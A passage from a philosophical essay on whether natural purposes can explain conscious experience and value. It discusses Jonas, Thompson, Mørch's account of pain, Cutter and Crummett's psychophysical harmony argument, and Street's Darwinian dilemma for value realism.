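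On Kant's view, purposes depend on the reasoning of the person who judges the tree, not on anything the tree undergoes, so his view does not show that purposes depend on experience. A botanist could agree with Kant that we must think of roots as being for feeding, and still doubt that a tree feels anything. Asma goes further and argues, against Nagel, that biological purposes are real and existed before any conscious minds did.

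### Jonas on metabolism and need

The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas (1903–1993) argued that the organism itself has the point of view. He begins, in *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966), with metabolism, the chemical processes by which a living thing builds and maintains itself from the matter it takes in. An animal remains the same animal while its matter constantly changes, so Jonas inferred that its identity depends on its form, which matter passes through as water passes through a wave. He already held this view in the *Didactic Letters to Lore Jonas, 1944*, written to his wife, where he described life as an organising form that "has itself for a goal".

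This gives an organism a kind of freedom, since it does not depend on any particular particles. But it dies if it stops replacing them. Jonas concluded that an organism is concerned about its own survival. He called this concern the "absolute interest of the organism in its own being and continuation" (quoted in Thompson 2022, *Could All Life Be Sentient?*). Thompson explains that Jonas considered concern to be part of how an organism exists and not a separate mental state, so a bacterium can have it without worrying. But Jonas also thought that anything with this concern has "inwardness", a subjective point of view.

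A candle flame seems to be a counterexample. It keeps roughly the same shape while its matter changes, and it goes out when the wax is gone, but few people would say that it is concerned about anything. The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo has proposed a condition called "adaptivity" that excludes flames. An adaptive system can register that it is approaching breakdown and act to prevent it. A flame does neither when the wax runs low. Di Paolo thinks Jonas's account already implied this condition.

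Jonas also explained how animals came to have richer inner lives than plants, a step Di Paolo describes in the review *"The Phenomenon of Life", by Hans Jonas*. An animal that moves around has to cross a distance to reach its food, so it needs perception to guide it. It also has to keep going until it gets there, and Jonas thought this was the role of emotions such as desire. Aristotle also explained sight and hearing by an animal's need to travel, but Jonas gave feeling a larger part in the explanation.

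His account also had to exclude machines. Some early writers on cybernetics, the study of self-regulating systems, considered a torpedo that steers toward its target to be intrinsically purposeful. Jonas replied that such a machine serves a purpose but has none of its own. The navy wants to sink the ship, but nothing is at stake for the torpedo. As Di Paolo puts it, a machine's purposes "do not feed back into its constitution", meaning that what the machine is made of does not depend on achieving them. The same is true of a thermostat. A bacterium, by contrast, eventually ceases to exist if it fails to find food. Di Paolo adds that Jonas did not settle whether a machine without metabolism could have purposes of its own.

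Jonas's distinction between serving a purpose and having one seems right. It shows that a bacterium has needs and a torpedo does not, but it does not show that the bacterium feels its needs.

### Whether only the living can recognise life

Jonas challenged the idea that purposes are viewpoint-free most directly when he claimed that "life can be known only by life". He imagined a God who knew all of physics and chemistry but had no body. This God could follow every particle that entered or left a bacterium, but would not recognise the bacterium as an individual with a purpose. Jonas thought we can recognise it because we know from our own bodies what it is like to need things and strive for them.

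Hverven and Netland (2021), in *Projection or encounter?*, set out several of Jonas's reasons for trusting this experience. One is that anyone who argues that there are no purposes is trying to convince people, and so is acting for a purpose. Another is that scientists decided to leave purposes out of their explanations rather than discovering that there were none. He also argued that, since human beings evolved from other organisms, it would be strange if only humans had purposes. Di Paolo says that, for Jonas, the theory of evolution gives some inwardness back to other organisms rather than depriving humans of their inner lives.

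The philosophers Mario Villalobos and Dave Ward object that Jonas projects human qualities onto nature. *Living systems* similarly argues that the way organisms interact with their surroundings does not justify describing them in terms of purposes. Hverven and Netland defend Jonas against the charge that he was hostile to science. But he judged how much purpose and inwardness an organism has by how closely it resembles a human being, and they worry that this could lead us to overlook creatures very different from us.

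The argument from evolution is good evidence that humans are not the only creatures with purposes or feelings, but it does not show when either first appeared. A capacity can appear partway through a line of descent, as flight did in the line that led to birds.

How we recognise a purpose also differs from what the purpose consists of. A gardener may realise that a tomato plant needs water because its drooping leaves remind her of being thirsty, but it does not follow that the plant feels thirsty.

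Even if Jonas is right that only a living thing can understand purposes, this requires only a very general point of view. Nagel shares that point of view with the bat, but sharing it did not let him know what sonar is like for the bat. Jonas's claim might help explain why the bat has any experience at all, but not why it has the particular experience it does.

### A bacterium and some sugar

Weber and Varela combine Jonas's philosophy with the theory of autopoiesis, or "self-production", which Francisco Varela and the biologist Humberto Maturana developed in Chile in the early 1970s. In a living cell, a network of chemical reactions makes the surrounding membrane, which keeps the chemicals together so that the reactions can continue. The cell therefore produces itself, much as Kant had said of organisms. Maturana and Varela originally thought that things were good or bad for a cell only from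 an observer's point of view. By 2002, Varela had come to think that this value belonged to the cell itself.

The standard example is a bacterium swimming toward sugar. It swims straight as long as it detects the sugar concentration rising. If the concentration falls, it tumbles at random until it happens to face a direction in which the concentration rises again. This lets it reach the sugar without a map of its surroundings, and it can avoid poisons in a similar way.

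Weber and Varela distinguish a bacterium's physical environment from its "world", which contains only what matters to it. Sucrose molecules are part of the physical environment, but they are food because the bacterium uses them to stay alive, not because of their structure. They conclude that even the simplest organisms have a "subjective perspective".

In *Mind in Life* (2007), Thompson developed "sense-making", Varela's term for what the bacterium does. "Sense" means both significance and direction, since the sugar matters to the bacterium, which swims toward it. On Thompson's account, an organism that produces itself and is also adaptive sets its own standard of good and bad, roughly whether something helps it stay alive.

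Unlike selected functions, this standard does not depend on evolutionary history. If a bacterium were created by chance, like Swampman, sugar would be good for it as soon as the bacterium began to maintain itself.

But these purposes still seem viewpoint-free. A microbiologist can find out what is good for a bacterium by adding different chemicals to several dishes and counting the cells that survive. She can also watch which way the bacteria swim. She doesn't need to know what it is like to be a bacterium, or whether it is like anything. If a bacterium's perspective consists only of what helps or harms it and how it responds, she can understand that perspective completely from the outside.

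### Having needs and feeling them

To answer this, a follower of Jonas has to show that the bacterium also *feels* that the sugar is good. Thompson considers an argument that runs roughly as follows.

1. Anything that produces itself and is adaptive responds to things as good or bad for it.
2. Every living thing produces itself and is adaptive.
3. Responding to things as good or bad requires feeling attracted to some of them and repelled by others.
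4. So every living thing has feelings.

Thompson accepts the first two steps but finds the third unsupported. The idea of responding to what is good or bad does not seem to include the idea of feeling it. We can also explain how bacteria swim by their sensitivity to chemicals, without assuming that they have feelings. He finds the same gap in Jonas, and in Weber and Varela, who do not explain why an organism with needs should also have experiences.

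A patient under general anaesthetic needs oxygen, and her body still regulates itself to keep her alive, but she feels nothing. So a need and a response to it do not always come with a feeling, even in an animal that can feel. Thompson warns against concluding from such cases that bacteria feel nothing, because an unconscious process in a conscious animal may be quite unlike the whole life of a bacterium. The warning is reasonable, but the example is only meant to show that needs and feelings are different things.

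Arthur Reber and František Baluška believe that all cells have feelings. They argue that without feelings an organism would have only fixed reflexes, and that the earliest cells needed more flexible behaviour to survive. Thompson asks why flexible behaviour should require feeling. Reber and Baluška point out that anaesthetics affect some single-celled organisms, such as paramecia. If anaesthetics always worked by removing feeling, this would be strong evidence that paramecia have feelings. Their critics answer that anaesthetics affect cells in many ways, so a paramecium could stop responding without ever having felt anything.

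Thompson also notes that an insect colony or an immune system may maintain itself as a cell does, but we do not usually think that either has feelings. So if all organisms feel, it must be because of something more than the ability to maintain themselves. The theory of self-production does not explain what this is.

### Learning and the sensitive soul

The biologists Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka agree that living things have goals, but they think experience came much later than life. In *The Evolution of the Sensitive Soul* (2019), they adapt Aristotle's distinction between the nutritive soul of plants, the sensitive soul of animals and the rational soul of humans. They treat these as three ways of being, each with its own kinds of goals. On their view, a bacterium has the goals of survival and reproduction, but only a creature with a sensitive soul has goals that it feels.

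To find out when feeling began, Ginsburg and Jablonka look for an ability that only a conscious animal could have. They borrow this method from research on the origin of life. Living things share many features, such as metabolism and self-regulation, but the chemist Tibor Gánti emphasised the capacity to pass on an open-ended range of variations to descendants. Ginsburg and Jablonka think that anything with this capacity must have the other features of life too, so it can serve as a sign of life.

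Their corresponding sign of consciousness is "unlimited associative learning". Suppose a bee finds nectar in a flower with an unfamiliar combination of colour and scent. It can learn that this combination predicts food, even if the food arrives after a short delay. It can then learn that another new sign predicts the flower, and change its response if the flower stops providing nectar. Ginsburg and Jablonka argue that such learning requires an animal to combine information from several senses, remember it over time, pay attention selectively and distinguish itself from its surroundings. They think most scientists would agree that a creature with all these abilities, and a few others, is conscious.

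They find such learning in most vertebrates, in some molluscs such as octopuses, and in some insects, including honey bees and fruit flies. They do not find it in nematode worms or the sea slug *Aplysia*. They treat this ability as a sufficient but not a necessary sign of consciousness, so an animal that lacks it might still have feelings.

Ginsburg and Jablonka therefore give a more definite answer than Jonas about which creatures have experiences. But their method assumes that the abilities on their list are enough for consciousness. Christopher Masciari and Peter Carruthers object that scientists agree only that these abilities accompany consciousness, not that consciousness consists of them. Heather Browning and Walter Veit add that we cannot test the sign on animals whose consciousness is in doubt, because we have no independent way to tell whether they are conscious.

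The theory also leaves the constitutive question open. A biologist can describe how a bee connects a scent with nectar without knowing what the nectar tastes like to the bee, and the description doesn't show why it should taste like anything. The theory contributes more to the historical question because, if correct, it may explain when animals with feelings appeared and what abilities they had.

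### Whether feeling could belong to life itself

Thompson no longer sees a good reason to restrict feeling to animals. In 2007 he tentatively restricted it to animals with nervous systems, but he now thinks he was confusing having a feeling with being able to recognise it as one's own. Ginsburg and Jablonka say that assuming bacteria have feelings is "an axiom, not an argument". Thompson answers that scientists may adopt such an assumption if it leads to useful experiments and theories, whose success would count in its favour.

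He also describes a circular problem that affects both sides. We need a reliable theory of consciousness to find out which organisms have feelings, but we cannot test such a theory without knowing which organisms have them. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith denies that bacteria have feelings because, when one looks at what they do, "feeling just seems to not be part of the picture". Thompson watched films of bacteria with the biologist Lynn Margulis, who thought bacteria were conscious, and he says he has no difficulty seeing feeling in what they do. It is hard to know which impression to trust.

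Thompson is right that the gap between needs and feelings does not prove that bacteria feel nothing. But the philosophers who hoped to explain experience by purpose needed to show how having purposes makes it intelligible that an organism feels anything, not just that bacteria might have feelings. Thompson concedes that sense-making does not provide that explanation.

In *Mind in Life*, Thompson also drew on Jonas's claim that only life can know life. He suggested that we can recognise an organism as alive only by relying on our own feeling of being alive, and that this entitles us to attribute such a feeling to all organisms. In his 2022 paper, he described this as an argument about what makes life intelligible to us, and admitted that it does not answer scientific questions about whether a bacterium's sensations are pleasant or unpleasant. The argument also has the same weakness as the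 gardener's comparison between her thirst and the tomato plant's.

Self-production may have a more modest role in a theory such as Nagel's. Even if all matter has some form of experience, panpsychists must explain why a dog has a point of view and a heap of sand does not. Thompson suggests that the boundaries of a subject may be those of a system that produces itself. A dog's purposes would then help explain why it is a single subject, although its experience would come from its matter. But each of the dog's cells also produces itself, so we would have to explain why the dog does not have trillions of separate points of view. Reber and Baluška believe that each cell keeps its own feelings and contributes to those of the whole animal. Thompson compares this to Leibniz's idea that we hear the roar of the sea by hearing countless waves we do not notice individually.

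Hanna rejects panpsychism and holds that only living things have minds. He distinguishes three levels. All organisms, including single cells, have "proto-consciousness", a minimal sensibility with little or no sense of self. Animals with minds are also aware of themselves in an unreflective way, and rational animals can think about themselves. He concludes that consciousness is no more mysterious than the lives of the animals that have it.

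Hanna's appeal to proto-consciousness avoids attributing human feelings to bacteria, but it is unclear what proto-consciousness is. If a bacterium that has it thereby has experiences, Hanna has assumed that experience exists in the simplest organisms without explaining why. If not, he still has to explain how experience arises in animals. Nagel's protomental properties raise a similar problem, although Hanna attributes proto-consciousness only to living things.

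Hanna also argues that any attempt to explain consciousness relies on it, since nobody can develop or read a theory without being conscious. He thinks this rules out any theory that reduces consciousness to physical or computational processes. But scientists use their eyes to study vision, and they have still been able to explain how eyes work. Our reliance on consciousness shows that it exists, but not that it can't be explained in other terms.

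## The reply that some purposes involve experience itself

Nobody could fully understand a purpose such as easing a headache without knowing how a headache feels. Such purposes are exceptions to the objection's third step, which said that facts about purposes are viewpoint-free. They might therefore help to explain experience, unless appealing to them already assumes it. Some philosophers start from the felt effort to escape a pain and treat it as a kind of directedness that we know by experiencing it. Others suggest that experience, or a fitting kind of experience, is the purpose of a law of nature or of the whole universe.

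### How pain makes sense of the effort to avoid it

David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that we never observe one thing *making* another happen. We see one billiard ball strike another and the second ball roll away, but we can easily imagine it staying where it was. In *Phenomenal Powers*, Hedda Hassel Mørch argues that pain is an exception. On her view, the way pain feels makes anyone who feels it try to avoid it.

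She asks readers to remember a strong pain, such as a bad toothache, as vividly as they can, and then to imagine that this feeling makes someone try to prolong it. We can imagine someone prolonging a toothache as a punishment, or a strange law of nature that links toothaches with efforts to prolong them. But it is very hard to imagine the effort coming from the way the toothache feels.

Mørch also imagines a woman called Maya, who has never been able to feel pain and does not know that people dislike it. One day she becomes able to feel it. Mørch thinks Maya would know from this single experience that other creatures will try to avoid pain too. In one version, Maya is so curious that she keeps touching an electric wire until the current stops. She never tries to let go, so she cannot learn what pain does by watching herself. She would still realise that, without her curiosity, the pain would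 have made her let go.

If Mørch is right, Maya can tell from how her pain feels what it is directed at. Philosophers who believe in powers say that salt is directed at dissolving even if it stays dry, but they know this only from what other salt has done.

Mørch allows that other motives can outweigh pain. People clean wounds and do painful exercises for the sake of something else, and she argues that masochists pursue pain for the pleasure that accompanies it. She also thinks the immediate effect of pain is only to make someone *try* to avoid it, and the attempt may fail.

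She also admits that we can apparently imagine pain having no effects at all. But she thinks we cannot imagine pain having effects because of how it feels unless those effects are efforts to avoid it. Maya's prediction therefore assumes that her pain has effects. Mørch suspects that an ideal observer of her own pain could not imagine it having none. Her second argument, which does not depend on this suspicion, is that we at least have a concrete idea of how a feeling *could* make something happen, but no such idea for billiard balls.

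Perhaps we just have a strong habit of associating pain with avoidance. Mørch replies that other strong expectations do not limit the imagination in this way. Babies seem to expect colliding objects to pass on their motion, but anyone can imagine a collision in which they don't. The philosopher Philip Goff suggests that pursuing pain for its own sake may seem impossible only because it would be so irrational. Mørch answers that it is no easier to imagine if we suppose that pain is not really bad. This answer is less convincing, because briefly supposing that pain is not bad may do little to weaken our deep conviction that it is.

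### Pain that does not bother the person who has it

People with a rare disorder called pain asymbolia report pain that does not hurt, and they have no inclination to avoid it. If their reports are accurate, pain does not always produce an effort to avoid it, even when no other motive interferes.

Mørch accepts the reports of people with asymbolia. Following the philosopher Nikola Grahek, she concludes that ordinary pain combines a sensation with a feeling of unpleasantness, much as flavour combines taste and smell. People with asymbolia have the sensation without the unpleasantness. Grahek also described patients with the opposite condition, who felt something unpleasant but could not describe it further. *Towards Affective-Evaluativism*, a paper about what makes pain unpleasant, describes the pains reported in asymbolia as having little or no unpleasantness. Mørch therefore restricts her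 claim to unpleasant pain.

This restriction would make the claim trivial if "unpleasant" just meant "something people try to avoid", but Mørch means a feeling that *explains* why people try to avoid it. As she says, though, there is no evidence that anyone has had this feeling without trying to avoid it, so the medical cases cannot show that the feeling and the aversion are distinct. Some philosophers think that a pain is unpleasant *because* we dislike it. Mørch thinks the reverse is true, since we seem to dislike pain because it feels bad. It does seem that way, but her argument depends heavily on how things seem.

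Experienced meditators pose another difficulty for Mørch's view. She concedes that it would be false if someone felt ordinary, undiminished pain with no inclination at all to avoid it, and she expects some meditators to say this has happened to them. She replies that others would deny it and that meditators can be wrong about their own experience. Both points may be true, but they make her view hard to test.

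### From felt effort to panpsychism

Physicists can say that electrons repel one another, but not what it is about electrons that makes them do so. Mørch argues that feelings are the only things we know of whose nature explains their effects. We must therefore either admit that we do not know what the powers of matter are like in themselves, or suppose that they resemble the powers of feelings. The second option leads to panpsychism, or to the view that matter has something like Nagel's protomental properties.

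Hume had noticed a similar connection but drew the opposite conclusion from it. He wrote that people may get their idea of force from the effort they feel when pushing against something heavy. But they also attribute force to lifeless things, which cannot feel effort, so he rejected this feeling as the source of an accurate idea of power.

Admitting ignorance seems a better option than Mørch allows. Someone who has tasted only one fruit has little reason to think that every fruit tastes the same. Mørch points out that physicalists cannot easily accept powers of an unknown kind, because they think physics could in principle describe everything fundamental. But this isn't a problem for someone who just doesn't know what an electron's power is like.

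Even if every power in nature is a kind of felt striving, experience explains the striving, not the reverse. Mørch says that people avoid pain because of how it feels. She treats why C-fibres go with pain, or why stepping on a nail hurts and a haircut does not, as a separate question. The purpose of escaping a pain is an exception to the objection's third step only because it includes the pain, so it cannot also explain why there is any pain.

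### James on pleasure, pain and survival

Mørch's view is more helpful with another puzzle, why feelings suit the behaviour that goes with them. William James discussed this puzzle in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), where he argued against the view that feelings have no effects and that nerves alone cause the body's movements.

James observed that pleasures generally go with what is good for an animal and pains with what harms it. Suffocation, hunger, burns and poison are disagreeable, while eating when hungry and resting when tired are pleasant. If feelings had no effects, he argued, burns might just as well give "thrills of delight" and breathing might be agony. An animal in agony at every breath would breathe as well as any other, because the agony would not affect its muscles. Natural selection therefore could not remove the agony.

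If feelings do have effects, natural selection can explain why pleasure tends to go with what benefits an animal and pain with what harms it. James imagined an animal that enjoyed suffocating so much that it put its head under water, and said it would live for four or five minutes. He admitted many exceptions, such as the pleasure of being drunk, but thought they involved experiences that were either not vital or not universal.

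However, James needs pleasure to attract and pain to repel, not just for feelings to have effects. If pleasure made animals withdraw from things and pain made them approach, natural selection would favour animals that felt pleasure when they were burnt and pain when they saw food, and they would survive as well as real animals do. Mørch provides a reason for the link James needs, arguing that if pain does anything because of how it feels, it repels. If she is right, natural selection can explain why animals feel pain when they are burnt rather than when they eat.

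### One pairing out of 120

In *Psychophysical Harmony*, Brian Cutter and Dustin Crummett base an argument for God on James's puzzle. They use "psychophysical harmony" to mean that experiences go with physical states, and with one another, in strikingly fortunate ways. They first assume dualism, with basic laws that link brain states to experiences and could have been different. They also assume that physical causes fully explain everything the body does, though they later argue that they need neither assumption.

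Damage to an animal's body causes a brain state that makes the animal avoid whatever did the damage. Natural selection can explain why animals have a brain state with these effects, but it cannot change the basic law that links this state to pain. If that law had linked the same state to pleasure instead, people would have felt pleasure when they were injured and still avoided whatever injured them.

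Cutter and Crummett find a similar fit between experiences and what people say about them. People say that red looks more like orange than like green, and it does. They compare this to a machine that makes a high sound just before it displays the word "HIGH" and a loud sound just before it displays "LOUD". A single mechanism inside the machine could explain why each word comes with a particular sound, but not why the words *describe* the sounds.

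An imaginary animal illustrates the argument. It pulls its paw out of a fire, looks for water, scratches itself, spits out rotten meat and lies down to sleep, and it can feel pain, thirst, itching, disgust and tiredness. If each behaviour goes with a different feeling, the first can go with any of the five, the second with any of the remaining four, and so on, which gives 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 possible pairings. Every feeling suits its behaviour in only one of these pairings, and none does in 44 of them. If all the pairings are equally likely, the probability of a complete fit is 1 in 120. With ten behaviours and ten feelings, it would be less than one in three million.

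Now suppose a God who cared about animals would have a one-half chance of choosing the pairing that fits. The fit would then be 60 times as likely with such a God as without one. Someone who had thought God a tenth as likely as no God should now think God six times as likely. Cutter and Crummett do the same kind of calculation, with an invented figure of 50 instead of 60. In *The Psychophysical Harmony Argument*, Safizadeh and Mohammadi-Rezaei (2026) reconstruct Cutter and Crummett's reasoning and try to make its conclusion certain rather than probable. That would require different kinds of premises, because comparing probabilities in this way does not yield certainty.

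The figure of 120 depends on how we count. If several behaviours could go with the same feeling, there would be 5⁵ = 3,125 pairings. If we counted only pleasant and unpleasant feelings, and only approach and avoidance, there would be two ways to match them, one of which would fit. It is not obvious which list we should use. We also have no observations of other universes to show how often each pairing occurs.

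Cutter and Crummett do not need the pairings to be exactly equal in probability. They think that, without a designer, simpler laws are more likely, and that the simplest laws would not produce a fit. For example, a very simple law might link every physical state to the same buzzing noise. But the laws that would give animals varied experiences are harder to rank by simplicity. A law linking approach to pleasure seems no more complicated than one linking it to pain.

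Mørch denies that all the pairings are possible. If feelings have their effects because of how they feel, pain could not have produced efforts to prolong it. Cutter and Crummett reply that this covers only the effort, which is itself mental. They can easily imagine a world in which a pain puts out a candle on the other side of the Earth and does nothing to help anyone avoid the pain. Mørch adds the principle that efforts tend to cause the actions they aim at, but she may have to accept it without explanation. Her view would then still leave something to luck, though much less.

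Some physicalists think that pain is identical to the state that makes animals withdraw from damage, so only one pairing was ever possible. Cutter and Crummett answer that we could not have known this before investigating. Pain might have turned out to be a state with quite different effects, for all we knew, so the fit should still surprise us. On this answer, the probabilities describe what a person could reasonably expect, not what could really have happened. It is disputable whether our ignorance about a necessary truth should count in favour of a designer.

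Adam Pautz doubts that a match is lucky just because things could have been otherwise. He thinks a serious puzzle requires three assumptions. In his version, the puzzle is why a brain state goes with a distinct experience whose role in providing reasons fits what the brain state does. Cutter and Crummett quote him saying he has no good response to it.

### A designer, a cosmic purpose or a law

Cutter and Crummett say that God would have a reason to make feelings fit behaviour, because the fit is valuable. Without it, creatures could not act sensibly on their desires or respond rationally to what they see. Pautz asks why we should not then believe in a God who loves cheese, given how much cheese there is. Cutter and Crummett reply that a God who knows what is good, and acts on it, does not need such an arbitrary preference.

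Suffering is a more serious problem. Severe pain gives a person a reason to escape it even when nothing can relieve it. Cutter and Crummett argue that harmony could still outweigh the evidence from suffering, and that people who disagree might consider a less powerful creator. Naturalism Next's *A Comprehensive Critique of the Argument from Psychophysical Harmony* (2023) objects that the world is less harmonious than they claim, and raises a "revenge" problem for God. If it is surprising that our desires suit our actions, it seems just as surprising that God's do. Nagel, who rejects design, would avoid this problem by appealing to laws.

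Philip Goff defends a view between these two in *Why? The Purpose of the Universe* (2023). He thinks the universe has a purpose, partly because the constants of physics fall within the narrow range that allows life. But he thinks the amount of suffering counts against an all-powerful and perfectly good God. He considers a designer with limited powers, laws of nature with ends built into them, and a universe that is a conscious mind with aims. Goff debated psychophysical harmony with Crummett on Premier Unbelievable, which described Goff's position as much closer to theism than ordinary materialism is.

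A limited designer or a conscious universe with limited powers may fit the evidence of suffering better than a perfect designer does. But both would explain our minds by another mind. Of Goff's three suggestions, only teleological laws could explain why there are minds at all without assuming that one already existed.

Bradford Saad proposed a law of this kind in 2019. As Cutter and Crummett describe it, an experience causes whatever physical state is the most appropriate response to it, within certain limits. Pain causes withdrawal because pain gives an animal reason to withdraw. In *Harmony in a panpsychist world* (2022), Saad sees two difficulties with using such laws to explain the fit. First, in the form he considers most promising, experiences would have effects that violate the laws of physics. Second, we could still ask why nature has these laws, when a vast number of others would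 not have produced a fit.

Cutter and Crummett mention a reversed version, on which a brain state produces whichever experience best suits what that state does. The law would serve an end, producing fitting experiences, without changing how any particle moves, so it would avoid Sean Carroll's objection to Nagel's laws. It would also answer part of the constitutive question. A burn would hurt rather than tickle because pain best suits a state that makes an animal withdraw.

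This is probably the best case that purpose could help explain experience, but many experiences might suit the same brain state equally well. Cutter and Crummett accept that if everyone's experiences of red and green were swapped, people's reports about colours would still be true. The law might therefore not explain why tomatoes look the way they do, or what sonar is like for a bat.

The law would also have to specify which brain states produce an experience. Like Dretske's theory, it has to account for the states that regulate blood pressure, which people usually do not feel even though these states have a job to do. If the law applied to every state with a job, we would have many more experiences than we do. If it applied only to some, we would still have to explain what makes those states conscious, which was the original question.

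Saad prefers a response that doesn't appeal to purpose. If someone called Winslow wins a lottery, his win is less puzzling once we learn that many people bought tickets. Saad suggests that if panpsychism is true, most experiences in the universe may not suit what follows them, and ours may be like the winning ticket. This makes it less surprising that *some* creatures have fitting experiences, but it may not explain why we do, just as the number of tickets sold may not explain why Winslow in particular won.

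*Consciousness, Harmony, Anthropic Reasoning* defends a different appeal to large numbers, on which there are many worlds and we could only have found ourselves in a harmonious one. Mørch, like Cutter and Crummett, rejects explanations of this type on the grounds that people could exist in a world where pain attracted them, and would only be more miserable. Cutter and Crummett allow that creatures with completely chaotic experiences might not count as observers, so this kind of selection might explain a little of the fit.

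### Why a link is worth having and how it works

A town's need for a bridge explains why the council built one, but not how the steel holds up the traffic. Similarly, God's belief that burns ought to hurt would explain why God linked C-fibres with pain, but not how a firing nerve comes to be felt. Cutter and Crummett do not claim to explain how this happens. They start from laws that link brain states to experiences and ask why those laws are so fortunate.

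A basic law that favoured value would leave the same gap. One could reply that there is nothing further to know about how a basic law works, and that physicists have to stop explaining somewhere too. This may be correct, but it applies equally to a basic law that linked C-fibres to pain for no purpose. The purposive law does make the link seem less arbitrary, because pain suits withdrawal in a way that pleasure does not, but we can see this only because we already know what pain is like.

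In *The Problem of Psychonomic Harmony*, Schmid asks why the laws linking physical states to experiences match the physical states of our universe, so that experiences occur at all. This question comes before the question of why feelings fit behaviour. A law that produced pain only from a certain arrangement of matter would produce none in a universe where that arrangement never occurred. Schmid thinks the existing explanations of harmony can be adapted to this question, but that several then face new difficulties. A purpose could explain the match if the laws and the matter both served the same end. But the laws would still have to produce experience from that matter, and none of these purposes explains how they do so.

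## Whether purpose in nature can explain value

A law that matched pain with withdrawal because the two suit each other would presuppose that pain gives an animal a reason to escape. Thomas Nagel thinks such reasons are as real as anything physicists describe, and that natural selection cannot explain how we come to know about them. He also appeals to purpose to explain value. Other philosophers, closer to Aristotle, look for value in the lives of particular kinds of animal.

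### A bias toward beings that have a good

Nagel is a realist about value. He thinks a migraine is bad and would still be bad if everyone believed it was good. He also thinks people can recognise such facts, at least roughly, and correct their opinions about them by reasoning.

Natural selection makes this ability puzzling. A strong dislike of pain kept our ancestors away from fires, and it would have done so whether pain was bad, good or neither. If this is the whole explanation of why we think pain is bad, we are right only by luck. Nagel does not believe we are right by luck, so he concludes that natural selection is not the whole explanation.

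He proposes that nature tends to produce beings that "have a good", meaning that things can go well or badly for them. Some of these beings become able to aim consciously at their own good, and eventually at "what is good in itself". On this view, value is no accident, because it is part of the reason life exists. The proposal needs the same kind of biased law as his account of consciousness.

At most, such a law would explain why there are creatures that suffer and know that suffering is bad. It would not explain why suffering is bad, since a law that favours creatures able to recognise value presupposes that there is value to recognise. Nagel may accept this limit, because he thinks basic judgements of value can be true without anything else making them true.

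### Street's dilemma

In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, Street (2006) had already drawn the opposite conclusion from the same conflict. She defines realism as the view that some facts about value hold independently of all our evaluative attitudes, including desires, feelings of approval and judgements. Other views also allow people to be mistaken about value. For example, if a person's reasons depend on what she would judge after thinking everything through, her current judgements can be wrong. Realists hold that she could still be wrong even after thinking everything through.

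Street begins with the influence of natural selection on what people value. Almost everywhere, people think that they owe more to their own children than to strangers and that they should repay kindness. Chimpanzees also seem to feel inclined to help those who have groomed them or shared food with them. Street thinks natural selection shaped simple tendencies to feel that a situation calls for a certain response. In her view, people don't inherit whole moral judgements, but these tendencies influenced the judgements they later put into words. If humans had evolved more as lions did, men might feel they should kill other men's children, and the mothers might not resent them for it.

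A realist has to explain how natural selection's influence on our value judgements is related to the truth about value. If there is no relation, we are like someone who sets out for Bermuda and lets the wind and tides steer the boat. We might reach the truth, but only by chance, so most of our judgements are probably false. Street argues that careful reflection would not correct this, because we can test values only against other values. If natural selection distorted the ones we started with, we would just be comparing some distorted judgements with others.

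The realist can say instead that natural selection favoured people who grasped the truth about value. Derek Parfit suggested that selection might have favoured human beings who responded to reasons, much as it favoured cheetahs that were fast. Street calls this the "tracking account" and treats it as a scientific hypothesis that competes with others. On her own hypothesis, the "adaptive link account", the judgement that one should help one's children works rather like the reflex that pulls a hand off a hot surface. It links a situation to a useful response, whether or not the judgement is true.

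The adaptive link account needs no independent facts about value. It is also clearer than the tracking account, because we can see why noticing a predator helps us survive, but not why noticing a fact about what we ought to do would. And it explains judgements that many of us now reject, such as the judgement that outsiders deserve worse treatment than members of one's own group. The tracking account cannot explain why people make that judgement by appealing to its truth. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, replies that the three main objections to tracking are all flawed, and that realists can therefore resist the dilemma.

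Some realists identify value with natural facts. If a woman's good is her long and healthy life, natural selection could have favoured an ability to notice it, as it favoured an ability to notice cliffs. Street thinks this only postpones the difficulty, because we still need to know which natural facts are valuable, and natural selection has influenced our opinions about that too.

### Choosing what to give up

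Street and Nagel agree that the following claims are very hard to hold together.

1. Some things are good or bad independently of all our attitudes.
2. Natural selection, and the culture and reflection that build on it, explain what we value without mentioning whether it really is valuable.
3. Many of our judgements about value are true, and not just by luck.

Street and Nagel both want to keep the third claim. Street gives up the first because she thinks the evidence for the second is good, although she admits that the details of her evolutionary story are speculative. In *Mind and Cosmos*, Nagel cites her argument but gives up the second claim instead, because he is more confident that pain is really bad than he is of any theory about where our motives came from.

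Nagel's confidence may not support as much as he thinks. Street can agree that a toothache is bad, but she denies that it would be bad regardless of everyone's attitudes, including the sufferer's own dislike of it. Most people are certain that toothaches are bad but have never considered this further claim, so their certainty does not automatically extend to it.

Nagel could answer that her definition of realism is too strict. He could hold that pain is bad partly because the person in pain minds it, but that its badness does not depend on what anybody *judges* about it. This seems a reasonable kind of realism, and it suggests that we know pain is bad by feeling it. But it also makes a law directed at value less necessary. Natural selection can explain why animals mind being burnt, provided that they have feelings at all, and on this view their minding it is part of what makes the pain bad.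 Judgements about justice are harder to explain in this way.

Nagel's law has another problem. If nature tends toward creatures that recognise what is good in itself, it is odd that their values so closely match what helped their ancestors reproduce, and that so many of them think badly of outsiders.

### The wolf that does not hunt

Aristotle thought each kind of living thing had its own good, so he did not need a tendency in the universe as a whole to explain value. The British philosopher Philippa Foot revived this idea in *Natural Goodness* (2001), drawing on the work of the American philosopher Michael Thompson (not Evan Thompson, who wrote *Mind in Life*).

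Michael Thompson argues in *Three Degrees of Natural Goodness* that every description of an organism's life relies on some idea of how its kind lives. When a bacterium divides, it has reproduced, but when a cell in a condor divides, the condor has only grown or maintained itself. Someone who looked at the dividing cell alone could not tell which had happened. We express our idea of how a kind lives in sentences such as "cats have four legs" or "cherry trees bloom in spring". These sentences can be true even when most members of the kind don't fit them. Tadpoles turn into frogs, for example, although most tadpoles die first. A cat with three legs does not refute the sentence about cats, but it falls short of the standard, and Foot calls this a natural defect.

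By Foot's standard, a feature's function is its place in the life that members of the species lead now, which is different from a selected function. In a passage that Hendley (2009) quotes in *Reassuring Ourselves of the Reality of Ethical Reasons*, Foot wrote that calling a feature an adaptation places it "in the history of a species".

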